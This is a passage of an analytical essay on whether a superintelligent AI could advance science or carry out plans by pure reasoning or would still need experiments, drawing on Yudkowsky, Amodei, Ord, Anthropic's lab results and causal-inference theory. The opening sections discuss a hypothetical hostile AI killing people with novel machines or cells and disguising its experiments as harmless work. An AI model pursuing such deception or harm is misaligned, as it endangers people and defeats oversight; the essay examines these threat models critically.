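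A third possibility is to use living cells, which already copy themselves. The critic concedes this but says that a superintelligence would have to make cells do something new, such as forming a network that runs software and communicates with the superintelligence. That would also be a large research project. This objection is weaker against a plan that uses cells only for things they already do. The critic also admits that there are probably much easier ways to kill people than building new machines, but says those would leave the AI without anyone to supply its chips and electricity.

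The last objection is that the system could disguise its experiments as harmless work. The critic doubts this would help in the short run, because most of what the system needs to learn is specific to these machines, and experiments on unrelated things would not reveal it. That seems right about unrelated work, but a laboratory might openly study similar parts for a legitimate purpose, and the system could learn from its results without disguising anything. The critic lists automated factories, better robots and more research on such machines among the developments that could weaken the argument over several decades.

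### Some tests or many

These arguments make a good case that a superintelligence would need some new experiments on an unfamiliar machine or an unstudied disease. If two hypotheses fit all existing data equally well but predict different outcomes for a plan, thinking harder can at most make one look more natural. Showing that the system would need many experiments takes a stronger argument.

Luuk argues that Archimedes was as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked too much of the knowledge that later generations built up, including algebraic notation, calculus, long records of the planets and the Michelson–Morley experiment on the speed of light. Only the last of these is an experiment. Planetary records come from passive observation, and notation and calculus come from thought, so a much faster thinker in ancient Syracuse might have produced the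 notation and calculus. Luuk also asks why Archimedes never proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which needed no experiments. The example shows that one human lifetime of thinking was not enough, but it doesn't show that more thinking would also have failed.

The number of possible designs is a second reason to expect many tests, though a huge number of possibilities does not by itself require a huge number of tests. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules, and notes that each promising one takes days or weeks to make and then needs years of trials. Singling out one possibility among 10³³ would take only about 110 yes-or-no answers if each answer ruled out half of those remaining. But real tests are rarely that informative, and nobody knows how to arrange them so that each one rules out half.

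Luuk argues more convincingly that discoveries depend on earlier discoveries. Suppose a project needs 110 answers and each test takes two weeks. If the researchers can run all the tests at once, they finish in two weeks. If each test depends on the answer to the previous one, they need more than four years, and extra laboratories will not help. A superintelligence could shorten this time by guessing the next few answers and running several possible follow-up tests at once, but only as far as its guesses were good.

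The need for many observations is clearest with rare effects. If the blood pressure drug destroys the liver of one patient in ten thousand, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. That figure follows from probability, so a superintelligence would need as many patients unless it could find the danger some other way, for instance by recognising an early chemical change in the blood of ordinary patients. To trust that sign, it would need to understand how the drug causes the damage, and establishing that may require experiments.

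### Human error as the reason for testing

Yudkowsky and Soares object that scientists insist on tests because scientists make mistakes, and they call the demand for new observations a crutch. Bacon gives this objection some support. He compared the human understanding to a false mirror, which distorts what it reflects by mixing in its own nature, and he wanted a method that guided the mind at every step, "as if by machinery". If humans need tests because their minds are flawed, a different kind of mind might need fewer of them.

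The reply works for tests that catch errors in reasoning, such as the error in Einstein's proof that his draft theory was unique, but not for tests that supply a missing fact. A flawless reasoner who knew only Newton's laws would still have had to observe falling bodies to learn that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. Correcting human bias also couldn't have established that equality as precisely as Eötvös's balance did.

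Many experiments can expose both errors in reasoning and unknown facts, so it is hard to say how many a better reasoner could drop. A drug trial can reveal a mistake in the chemist's calculations or an enzyme that nobody knew about, and the chemist cannot know beforehand which it will reveal. A superintelligence might be sure of its calculations, but it could not infer from that whether the patients had an unknown enzyme.

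## The case that experiments stay necessary but become fewer and faster

How much a better reasoner could speed up science depends on which parts of the work are limited by thinking and which are limited by something else. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, tried to separate the two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. It can order materials, direct technicians and control laboratory robots.

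Amodei rejects two extreme forecasts: that powerful AI would solve every scientific problem within days, and that missing data and slow institutions would hold it back so much that its intelligence hardly mattered. Yudkowsky might object that powerful AI falls well short of a superintelligence. Amodei expects it to build smarter successors, but he thinks their extra intelligence would achieve less than people imagine because other things would already be limiting progress.

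### Marginal returns to intelligence

The marginal return to labour is the extra output from adding one more worker while everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask, similarly, how much more intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon.

Amodei names five things that could hold back a very intelligent system. First, the outside world limits how fast experiments can go, because cells and animals take as long to respond as they always did, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. Second, data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few collider results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger collider built sooner. Third,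 some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. Fourth, people impose limits through trial regulations, reluctance to change their habits and the behaviour of governments. Fifth, physical laws limit, for example, how fast a signal can travel and how little energy a computation can use.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system can work on reducing them. It might learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or develop instruments that collect the missing data. Only the laws of physics stay completely fixed. The need for experiments would therefore hold a system back more in a plan that must succeed within weeks than in a ten-year programme, which would leave time to get round some of the limits.

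A hostile system could ignore many of the limits people impose, but the other four would apply to it as much as to any drug company.

### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool. One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from a bacterial immune system. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten a year, five to ten years would produce 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take biologists about 50 to 100 years.

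He has several reasons for thinking that intelligence is the limit on these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many came from small projects that few people believed in. Most do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. Some came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, he writes, and took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

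The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because a lack of insight doesn't explain the whole delay. In the 1980s, biologists had noticed only an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. They didn't know that the repeats belonged to an immune system, and it took experiments with bacteria and viruses, some twenty years later, to establish that. A better reasoner might have guessed the function and run the decisive experiment earlier. Repeated success isn't proof of skill alone either, because successful researchers also tend to get the best equipment and the most students.

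Amodei doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because he says too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which averages at least 100 per year. The two views are consistent if experiments delay each project but don't limit how many can run at once. For example, a treatment might need six rounds of animal tests, each lasting four months and depending on the one before. Those tests would take two years, however intelligent the system running them. But with enough laboratories, the system could complete a thousand such projects in the same two years.

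Amodei doesn't estimate how many rounds of experiments would be needed, though the number matters a great deal. He says only that scientists must repeat experiments some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce, and that a drug might need "a few tries" in clinical trials.

He also expects better drugs to need smaller trials. Suppose blood pressure readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial then needs about 400 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers pressure by 3 points, but only about 16 per group if the drug lowers it by 15. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, in his view, could have approved in about two. But large benefits don't make rare harms easier to find, so a search for the rare liver damage would still take about 30,000 patients.

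Amodei appears to stand by his estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on the dangers of AI, he repeats his definition of powerful AI unchanged. Anthropic's head of life sciences partnerships told Fortune in February 2026 that the 2024 essay and its "compressed 21st century" had inspired him. The five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists, so today's systems can't confirm or refute the figure. Amodei himself calls it a guess, and his company sells AI to biologists.

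### A minimum time for each round

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, also writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to gain knowledge. He adds that it could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might find chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents too hard to predict. He lists the need for experiments among possible limits on AI without arguing for it separately, so his claim adds little to the case against pure thought.

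Ord's mathematics is more useful. He studies AI systems that help to build better AI systems, and calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems take two years to double the speed of computer chips. They then run on the faster chips, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take four years in total.

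Now suppose that nobody can design, build and test a new chip in less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months in total, but each one after that takes a month. After four years, chips are 64 times faster than at the start, instead of infinitely fast. A year later, they are another 4,096 times faster.

Real chips would hit other limits long before that. The example shows that a minimum time for each test can rule out infinite growth but still allow extremely fast growth. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely, though it would differ between kinds of improvement. Rewriting the software around an AI model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

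### Choosing the next test

A system that cannot shorten its tests may still learn more from each one. Statisticians compare possible tests by expected information gain, the average amount by which a test's result would reduce the experimenter's uncertainty.

Suppose that one of 16 valves leaks and that each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A mechanic can connect any group of valves to a gauge overnight and see in the morning whether the group holds its pressure. The uncertainty at the start is 4 bits, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 possibilities. If the mechanic tests a single valve, there is a 1 in 16 chance of finding the leak, which leaves no uncertainty. There is a 15 in 16 chance of being left with 15 suspects, or 3.907 bits. The expected information gain is

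4 − (1/16 × 0 + 15/16 × 3.907) = 0.34 bits.

If one of sixteen valves is faulty, testing eight together leaves eight suspects whatever the gauge shows, which reduces the uncertainty from 4 bits to 3. A mechanic who halves the suspects with each test finds the faulty valve in 4 tests. Testing the valves one at a time takes 8.4 tests on average and at most 15, since the last valve must be the faulty one if the others all work.

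No reasoner, however intelligent, could guarantee finding the valve in fewer than four such tests, but existing data can lower the average. If old repair records indicate a 50% chance that a particular valve is faulty, the mechanic should test that valve alone first, which brings the average to about three nights. The records therefore save about one night, compared with more than four saved by choosing the tests well.

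Some problems also allow the tests to run at the same time. If one of 16 batches of a chemical were contaminated, a technician could put each batch into a different combination of four mixtures and test all four at once. The pattern of contaminated mixtures would identify the bad batch in a single night.

Experiments in biology are rarely this tidy. If the gauge is wrong one time in ten, each reading gives at most 0.53 bits, and the mechanic needs about eight readings to be nearly sure. More seriously, the calculation covers only the explanations the experimenter has thought of. If the leak is in the gauge's own hose, every group will lose pressure, and the halving method will lead the mechanic to a working valve. A careful reasoner would keep some probability for "something else" and occasionally test for it. A superintelligence would probably think of the hose, but it might not think of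 an enzyme that nobody has observed.

### AI joined to laboratories

In 2026, Anthropic reported several projects that combined its AI model, Claude, with laboratory work. In one, Claude designed protein binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule and can serve as the basis for drugs. Adaptyv Bio, a company with an automated laboratory, described how Anthropic tested two versions of Claude on this task. Adaptyv Bio hopes for a loop in which an AI system designs thousands of molecules, sends them to a robotic laboratory and learns from the results.

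The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives hit rates of over 20%. Two outside laboratories made the measurements, which makes the results more credible than computer scores would be. However, Anthropic published the results itself, and Adaptyv Bio has an interest in showing that its laboratory is useful.

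At a hit rate of 20%, a plan that needs one particular protein design to work the first time will probably fail. A drug company can instead test a batch of designs and keep the best one. If it orders ten for the same target, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%. Designs by the same system probably share some mistakes, so the true figure may be lower. A superintelligence would presumably have a higher hit rate, but if a plan needed ten new proteins to work together, even a 90% hit rate would mean that all ten worked only about 35% of the time.

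Anthropic also tested Claude on the analysis of finished measurements. It gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw data on the identity and purity of a chemical, with a two-sentence prompt. Claude returned its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed the same follow-up test that the laboratory had run three days earlier. The Next Web notes that a chemist needs 30 minutes to an hour per sample for this work, while the laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude was perhaps two or three times faster than a chemist at the analysis. Most of the four days must have gone on other things, and a laboratory would have to reorganise its work to save that time.

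Biologists at the Allen Institute, which has a partnership with Anthropic, are trying to reduce delays of this kind. According to Fortune, they use Claude to analyse and label data and to coordinate research, tasks that can stretch a project into years. This could shorten the wait between experiments, although it doesn't make cells grow faster.

### The enzyme system of September 2026

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. Its scientists had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (2026) reports that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidates down to 20 and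 wrote a report on each. One copy was reading the raw DNA of viruses that infect bacteria when it noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats near the gene for a reverse transcriptase. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

Anthropic named the system ART. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the company claimed to have discovered the row of repeats and a neighbouring gene of unknown function. Anthropic said this type of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

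Claude also used data from a 2022 experiment in which researchers had recorded the viral RNA in a microbe infected with viruses of this kind. It retrieved the data and reported that the microbe had made large amounts of RNA from the repeats. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists then did all the new laboratory work. They found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. The company published the results before anyone outside it had reviewed them. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing or explain what was happening.

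Within days of Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes since he came across them in 2022. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives his account. A company he advised included the enzymes in a patent filing in 2023. His group noticed the repeats more than a year before the announcement and analysed the same 2022 data, but had not yet published its findings.

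The group had also used Claude for three years to write code and edit drafts. Mestre says he gave it drafts of his dissertation and a paper on the enzymes, and that his colleagues uploaded further details. He suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models, though he says he cannot be sure and that coincidences happen. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seem to show Claude was extensively involved in his research, but they don't show whether any of the group's material reached the 950 copies that did the search.

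If people had already described the repeats to Claude, the 21 hours measure how quickly it could find them. Otherwise, Claude repeated part of a specialist group's work in less than a day. Even then, comparing 21 hours with four years would be wrong, because Mestre's group didn't spend all that time searching for the repeats. A fairer comparison is with the weeks or months an expert would need, though that estimate comes from Anthropic, the company making the claim.

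Claude spotted the repeats in DNA sequences that other people had already collected, so that step needed no new experiment. Mestre's group identified them with help from the 2022 RNA data, which also came from other people's work. Neither Claude nor Anthropic's scientists have been able to work out the system's function from the sequences. ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in the 1980s, when biologists had seen the repeats but did not know their purpose. If Amodei is right, AI systems working with biologists will need experiments to find ART's function, but should find it in far less than the twenty years it took for CRISPR.

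## How much can be learned from data already collected

The DNA sequences may be enough to work out what ART does, in which case a better reasoner would have done so. But if several functions fit the sequences equally well, no reasoner could tell which is right without other data.

### The limit on each observation

Yudkowsky accepts in *That Alien Message* that one more bit eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. A lucky answer can eliminate more, as when the first valve a mechanic tests is the leaking one, but no yes-or-no question eliminates more on average than one that splits the possibilities into two equally likely groups.

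Twenty independent, error-free answers to yes-or-no questions can single out one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) equally likely hypotheses. Ten more answers would be enough for a billion.

Measured in bits, even a little data looks like plenty. One uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear there is a limit to what can be learned from data, they assume it must be close to what humans manage. He writes that a supernova's power is also limited, but still far more than a flame-retardant suit could withstand.

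However, he also gives two reasons why a file can contain much less information than its size suggests. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. A hospital that copies a patient's file into ten databases learns nothing new about the patient. A million randomly assigned record numbers contain no information about whether a drug harms the liver.

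### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky compares his fictional physicists with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight. The method discards every program whose output does not match the data so far, then predicts the next bit by a weighted vote among the rest.

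Suppose the data consist of the pair 01 repeated fifty times. A short program that prints 01 forever matches the data, and so does a longer one that prints 01 fifty times and then only ones. The second program also has to specify when to switch and what to print afterwards. If that takes ten extra bits, the method gives the first program about a thousand times as much weight as the second, and predicts that the next bit will be a zero.

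No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer therefore cannot always determine whether to keep running a program or discard it. Real reasoners have to approximate the method by considering fewer hypotheses for a limited time.

Solomonoff induction still helps to show that thinking cannot replace missing evidence. If two programs print exactly the same data, their relative weights never change, and the shorter program keeps the higher weight it started with.

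### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's most disputed claim about data is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be directly considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He writes that it might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends. He points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein used it, and that the physics of our universe is not very complicated.

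In a long rebuttal, the blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, interprets the claim to mean that a superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after seeing three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass.

Even according to the rebuttal, a superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple has turned slightly between two frames, points near the middle of the red patch have moved further than points near its edge, and markings have disappeared on one side and appeared on the other. A reasoner could guess from this that the patch is a solid three-dimensional object. With a third frame, it could see that the apple's speed is changing.

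After that, each frame adds less. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that could show that the acceleration isn't constant. By the twenty-first frame, the reasoner can predict nearly everything the camera will record. Better equipment doesn't necessarily help. titotal writes that in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera gives little more information than a Game Boy camera.

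Seeing that an apple falls with constant acceleration is also far from enough to infer Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another. The apple would fall the same way inside an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything equally, or if objects simply sped up until something stopped them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. A video of two apples even seems to count against attraction between masses, because they fall side by side without visibly approaching each other.

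In fact they do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to record. For two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the force is

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post gives less than a tenth of this figure because it leaves out the division by mass, but its argument still holds. After ten seconds in empty space, each apple would have moved 1.3 nanometres, or about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers one millimetre. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple pulls on it.

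A superintelligence could average out random breezes over millions of videos, but not an error that always points the same way. Two apples side by side, for example, might alter the airflow so that it always pushes them slightly together. In the 1790s, Henry Cavendish isolated and measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. He used lead balls of about 160 kg and a torsion balance, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out air currents.

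From this, titotal concludes that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than humans did, but not without the experiments. The second claim goes too far. Newton worked out how gravity weakens with distance a century before Cavendish's measurement, largely from the motions of the Moon and planets. Those bodies are enormous and move through almost empty space, so astronomers could see the effect of gravity without isolating it themselves. The webcam footage is inadequate because it shows the wrong things, and observations from a telescope might have been enough.

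### What the commenters replied

Several commenters defended parts of Yudkowsky's claim. Some thought the light in the picture would be more useful than the fall. A real photograph has shadows that reveal the light source and colour fringes from the lens. A superintelligence might use these to develop a theory of light, then special relativity, and then general relativity, much as physicists did. The rebuttal's author replied that a webcam records only three colour values per pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

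As a trick, the rebuttal also used computer graphics for its pictures of an apple and of grass, made with software that did not include general relativity. A superintelligence shown such pictures would have to consider that its world might run on simpler rules.

Another commenter estimated that the laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes. Even so, the images may not be enough to identify the laws, because a program that reproduces them must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws do. Solomonoff induction might therefore favour cruder physics if that made the rest of the program shorter.

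The best reply was that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that found curved geometry as natural as flat geometry. Such a mind would have no reason to rule out either theory until it found evidence that distinguished them. The rebuttal's author conceded that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, but not for someone who had seen only three pictures.

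This reply makes the claim more plausible, but it also means the apple contributes very little. For an apple near the ground, Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ by about one part in a billion. They predict the same pixels, so the frames give no evidence for one over the other. A superintelligence that considered general relativity after seeing three frames would have been relying on mathematics it could have explored without them.

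Yudkowsky's wording allows this weaker reading, because a hypothesis can be invented without being confirmed. An unconfirmed hypothesis can still help a planner who can prepare for it to be either right or wrong, as the builders of the GPS satellites did with their two clocks. A planner who has to choose one theory would need better data.

As titotal acknowledges, a real superintelligence would start with more than three pictures. It would have everything humans have recorded, but even an enormous archive can lack the information needed to determine what an action would cause.

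### Seeing and doing

A shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste often buy floss too, but the records alone cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) uses these examples to distinguish association (what tends to occur together) from intervention (what happens if someone changes something).

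Medical records have the same problem. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,200 patients, half of whom took a certain drug. Of those who took it, 80% recovered, compared with 40% of those who did not.

One explanation is that the drug works. The two groups were alike, and the drug raised the recovery rate from 40% to 80%.

Another explanation is that the drug does nothing, and doctors gave it mostly to patients with a mild form of the illness. Suppose 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, with or without the drug. Of the 600 patients who took it, 500 had mild cases and 100 had severe ones, so 450 + 30 = 480 recovered, or 80%. Of the 600 who didn't, 100 had mild cases and 500 had severe ones, so 90 + 150 = 240 recovered, or 40%. The hospital did not record how severe each case was.

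| Explanation | Recovery among those who took it | Recovery among those who did not | Recovery if everyone took it | Recovery if nobody took it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 80% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Mild cases got the drug | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Neither ten million more records of the same kind nor a faster mind would help, because both explanations predict the same records equally well. But a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss to about half of 200 patients would probably show which explanation is right. If the drug works, about 80 of the patients who got it and 40 of those who didn't should recover. If it doesn't work, about 60 in each group should recover.

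Existing records can even make a harmful policy look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug whose users survive 74% of the time, compared with 32% for everyone else. Yet only 25% of the population would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors gave it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which in this example occurs only in resistant patients. The doctors chose well, but someone who knew only who took the drug and who survived might recommend it to everyone.

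The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged such questions in a hierarchy. The lowest level covers what someone would see, such as how often users of the drug survive. The middle level covers what would happen if someone acted, such as how many patients would survive if everyone were given the drug. The highest level covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug.

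Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level almost never determine all the answers at the level above. "Almost never" means that if someone picked a causal model at random, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance of picking an exception would be zero. There are no exceptions between the levels of seeing and doing, because for every causal model there is another that predicts the same observations but different results for some action. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion.

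Extra computing power does not get around the theorem, because the limit comes from missing information. But the theorem applies only to a reasoner who has nothing but observations and makes no assumptions about how the system works. Published experimental results are more than observations in this sense, because they record what happened when someone intervened. The theorem also means only that at least one causal question will be unanswerable from observations, not that all of them will be.

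### A panel of switches

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how much information can be missing from observational data. One of its examples works like a panel with a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps. Every relay follows the master switch. Each lamp lights only if the master switch and all the relays connected to that lamp are on. An observer sees either everything on or everything off, no matter which relays are connected to which lamps.

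The 100 possible wires between relays and lamps allow 2¹⁰⁰ wirings, about a million trillion trillion. If all of them were equally likely at the start, someone who watched the panel forever would have only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of guessing the right one. Solomonoff induction would favour the simplest wirings, such as no wires at all, whether or not they were right. But an electrician could find the answer in ten tests, each time holding one relay off while the master switch was on and noting which lamps went dark.

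The example is extreme because its relays never fail. On a real panel, a relay would occasionally stick, and its lamps would go dark. Someone who knew that relays control lamps, and not the reverse, could eventually work out the wiring just by watching. Emadi proves more generally that an observer who knows which parts directly affect which can work out nearly everything about the results of interventions, provided that random disturbances affect each part independently and every combination of states sometimes occurs. A hidden common cause, such as the severity of the patients' illness, can bring back much of the uncertainty.

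### How many experiments are needed

Where observation is not enough, the number of experiments needed can still be small. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, studied how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among N quantities. If each experiment randomizes only one quantity, N − 1 experiments are enough and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment can randomize many quantities at once, the number falls to about log₂(N) + 1.

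For 1,024 genes, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023. A biologist could give each gene a different ten-digit binary number. In the first experiment, they would set the activity of every gene whose first digit is 1 and watch the others. In the second, they would do the same with the second digit, and so on. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the biologist controls one of the pair and watches the other. The biologist controls gene 1111111111 in all ten experiments and so never sees how it behaves on its own. The eleventh experiment is therefore to observe all the genes without changing anything.

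The biologist can plan all eleven experiments in advance and run them at the same time, which fits the view that a superintelligence would need fewer and faster experiments. But eleven is the number of kinds of experiment, and each kind might require thousands of cells. The result also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no genes affect one another in a loop, though real genes often do.

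Hidden causes make the problem much harder. Eberhardt (2013), in *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, shows that without further assumptions, the worst case requires an experiment that controls every quantity except one. With 1,024 genes, the biologist would have to control 1,023 at once, and would need a series of similarly demanding experiments.

He also gives an unusual case in which two causal models predict the same results for every possible experiment on the measured quantities, although only one includes a certain direct effect. Experiments therefore cannot always show which causes are at work. A planner who intended to act only on those quantities would not need to know which model was correct, because both predict the same outcome for every such action.

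### Assumptions in place of experiments

Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that working out the consequences of interventions takes more assumptions than studying associations does. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind, combined with stated assumptions, would determine it. The drug's effect is not identifiable from the hospital's records alone. It becomes identifiable if the hospital also records how severe each case is, and nothing else influences both who gets the drug and who recovers. An analyst could then compare treated and untreated patients whose cases are equally severe.

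Eberhardt reports that assumptions can sometimes replace experiments entirely. Observations alone identify the causal structure if there are no hidden common causes, each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, and the noise does not follow a bell curve.

Data collected without an experiment can sometimes show which of two quantities depends on the other. Suppose one machine reports the roll of a die, and a second reports the same number, plus 1 if a coin lands heads. For any roll, the second number is equally likely to be the same or one higher. The pattern is uneven in the other direction, because if the second number is 7, the die must have shown 6, but if it is 4, the die could have shown 3 or 4. This unevenness indicates that the second number depends on the first. If the random amount added followed a bell curve instead, the two directions could look exactly alike.

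These assumptions are claims about the world, and a superintelligence might have better reasons to believe them than a human analyst. It could know the drug's chemistry well enough to be fairly sure what the drug does in the body. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows a system's mechanisms can calculate the results of an intervention directly, and they mention molecular biology and Newtonian physics as fields where this may be feasible. If the necessary mechanism is unknown, however, the superintelligence has to learn it from somewhere.

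Hospital records are a hard case because they reflect both patients' physiology and the way hospitals care for them. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines how far researchers can separate the two. In its model, nobody directly observes a patient's true condition, and the hospital affects both what is recorded and how the patient fares. Under these assumptions, the recorded data do not determine how outcomes depend on the true condition.

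Genetic inheritance sometimes provides something close to an experiment. Some people carry a gene variant that weakens the protein targeted by the blood pressure drug. A child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene largely by chance, much as a coin toss assigns patients in a trial, so neither choice nor illness determines who carries the variant. If carriers have lower blood pressure and fewer strokes than their siblings without the variant, that is good evidence that weakening the protein is beneficial. A superintelligence could search existing genetic databases for thousands of comparisons like this.

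But carriers have had a weaker protein since before birth, whereas a patient might start taking the drug at sixty. And if the drug damages the liver through a chemical reaction unrelated to its target, that damage won't appear in the carriers' records.

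## Whether computer simulation can replace the laboratory

If no existing record shows what the blood pressure drug does to the liver, a superintelligence might try to calculate the effect. The physical laws it would need are already known. Electrons determine how atoms bond and whether one molecule reacts with another, and in 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that describes their behavior. However, the equation is hard to solve for more than a few electrons.

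### Too many arrangements

Electrons repel one another, so a physicist cannot work out separately where each one goes. The exact solution, called the wavefunction, gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

Suppose the physicist divides space into a coarse grid with 10 points in each of three directions, or 1,000 points. One electron can be at any of them, so its wavefunction takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons have 1,000 × 1,000 arrangements, and each further electron multiplies the total by another 1,000, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory could handle only one more electron. In general, N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction take K³ᴺ numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. Their wavefunction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers on the coarse grid, more than there are atoms in the observable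 universe.

This rules out writing down the whole table, but there may be ways to avoid it. Benzene, a ring of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, has 42 electrons, so its table on the same grid would have 10¹²⁶ entries. In *Neural Scaling Laws Surpass Chemical Accuracy for the Many-Electron Schrödinger Equation*, Jiang, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to represent the wavefunction in compressed form. They trained it without laboratory data by adjusting it to lower the energy, since the correct wavefunction has the lowest possible energy. After extrapolating from networks of increasing size, they came within 1 kilojoule per mole of the reference energies for benzene and other small molecules. Chemists usually accept an error about four times larger, 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy.

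The computing this method required grew roughly as the number of electrons to the power of 5.2, which is far slower than exponential growth but still steep. A drug molecule with 210 electrons has five times as many as benzene, so it would take about 4,300 times as much computing. The calculation would also have to include the water around the drug and any enzyme it interacts with, which can have thousands of atoms.

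### The band gap

One computational physicist who doubts the scenario in *AGI Ruin* uses the band gap to illustrate the problem. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED, the light that a solar cell absorbs and how a transistor works. The physicist asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new crystal to within 1%.

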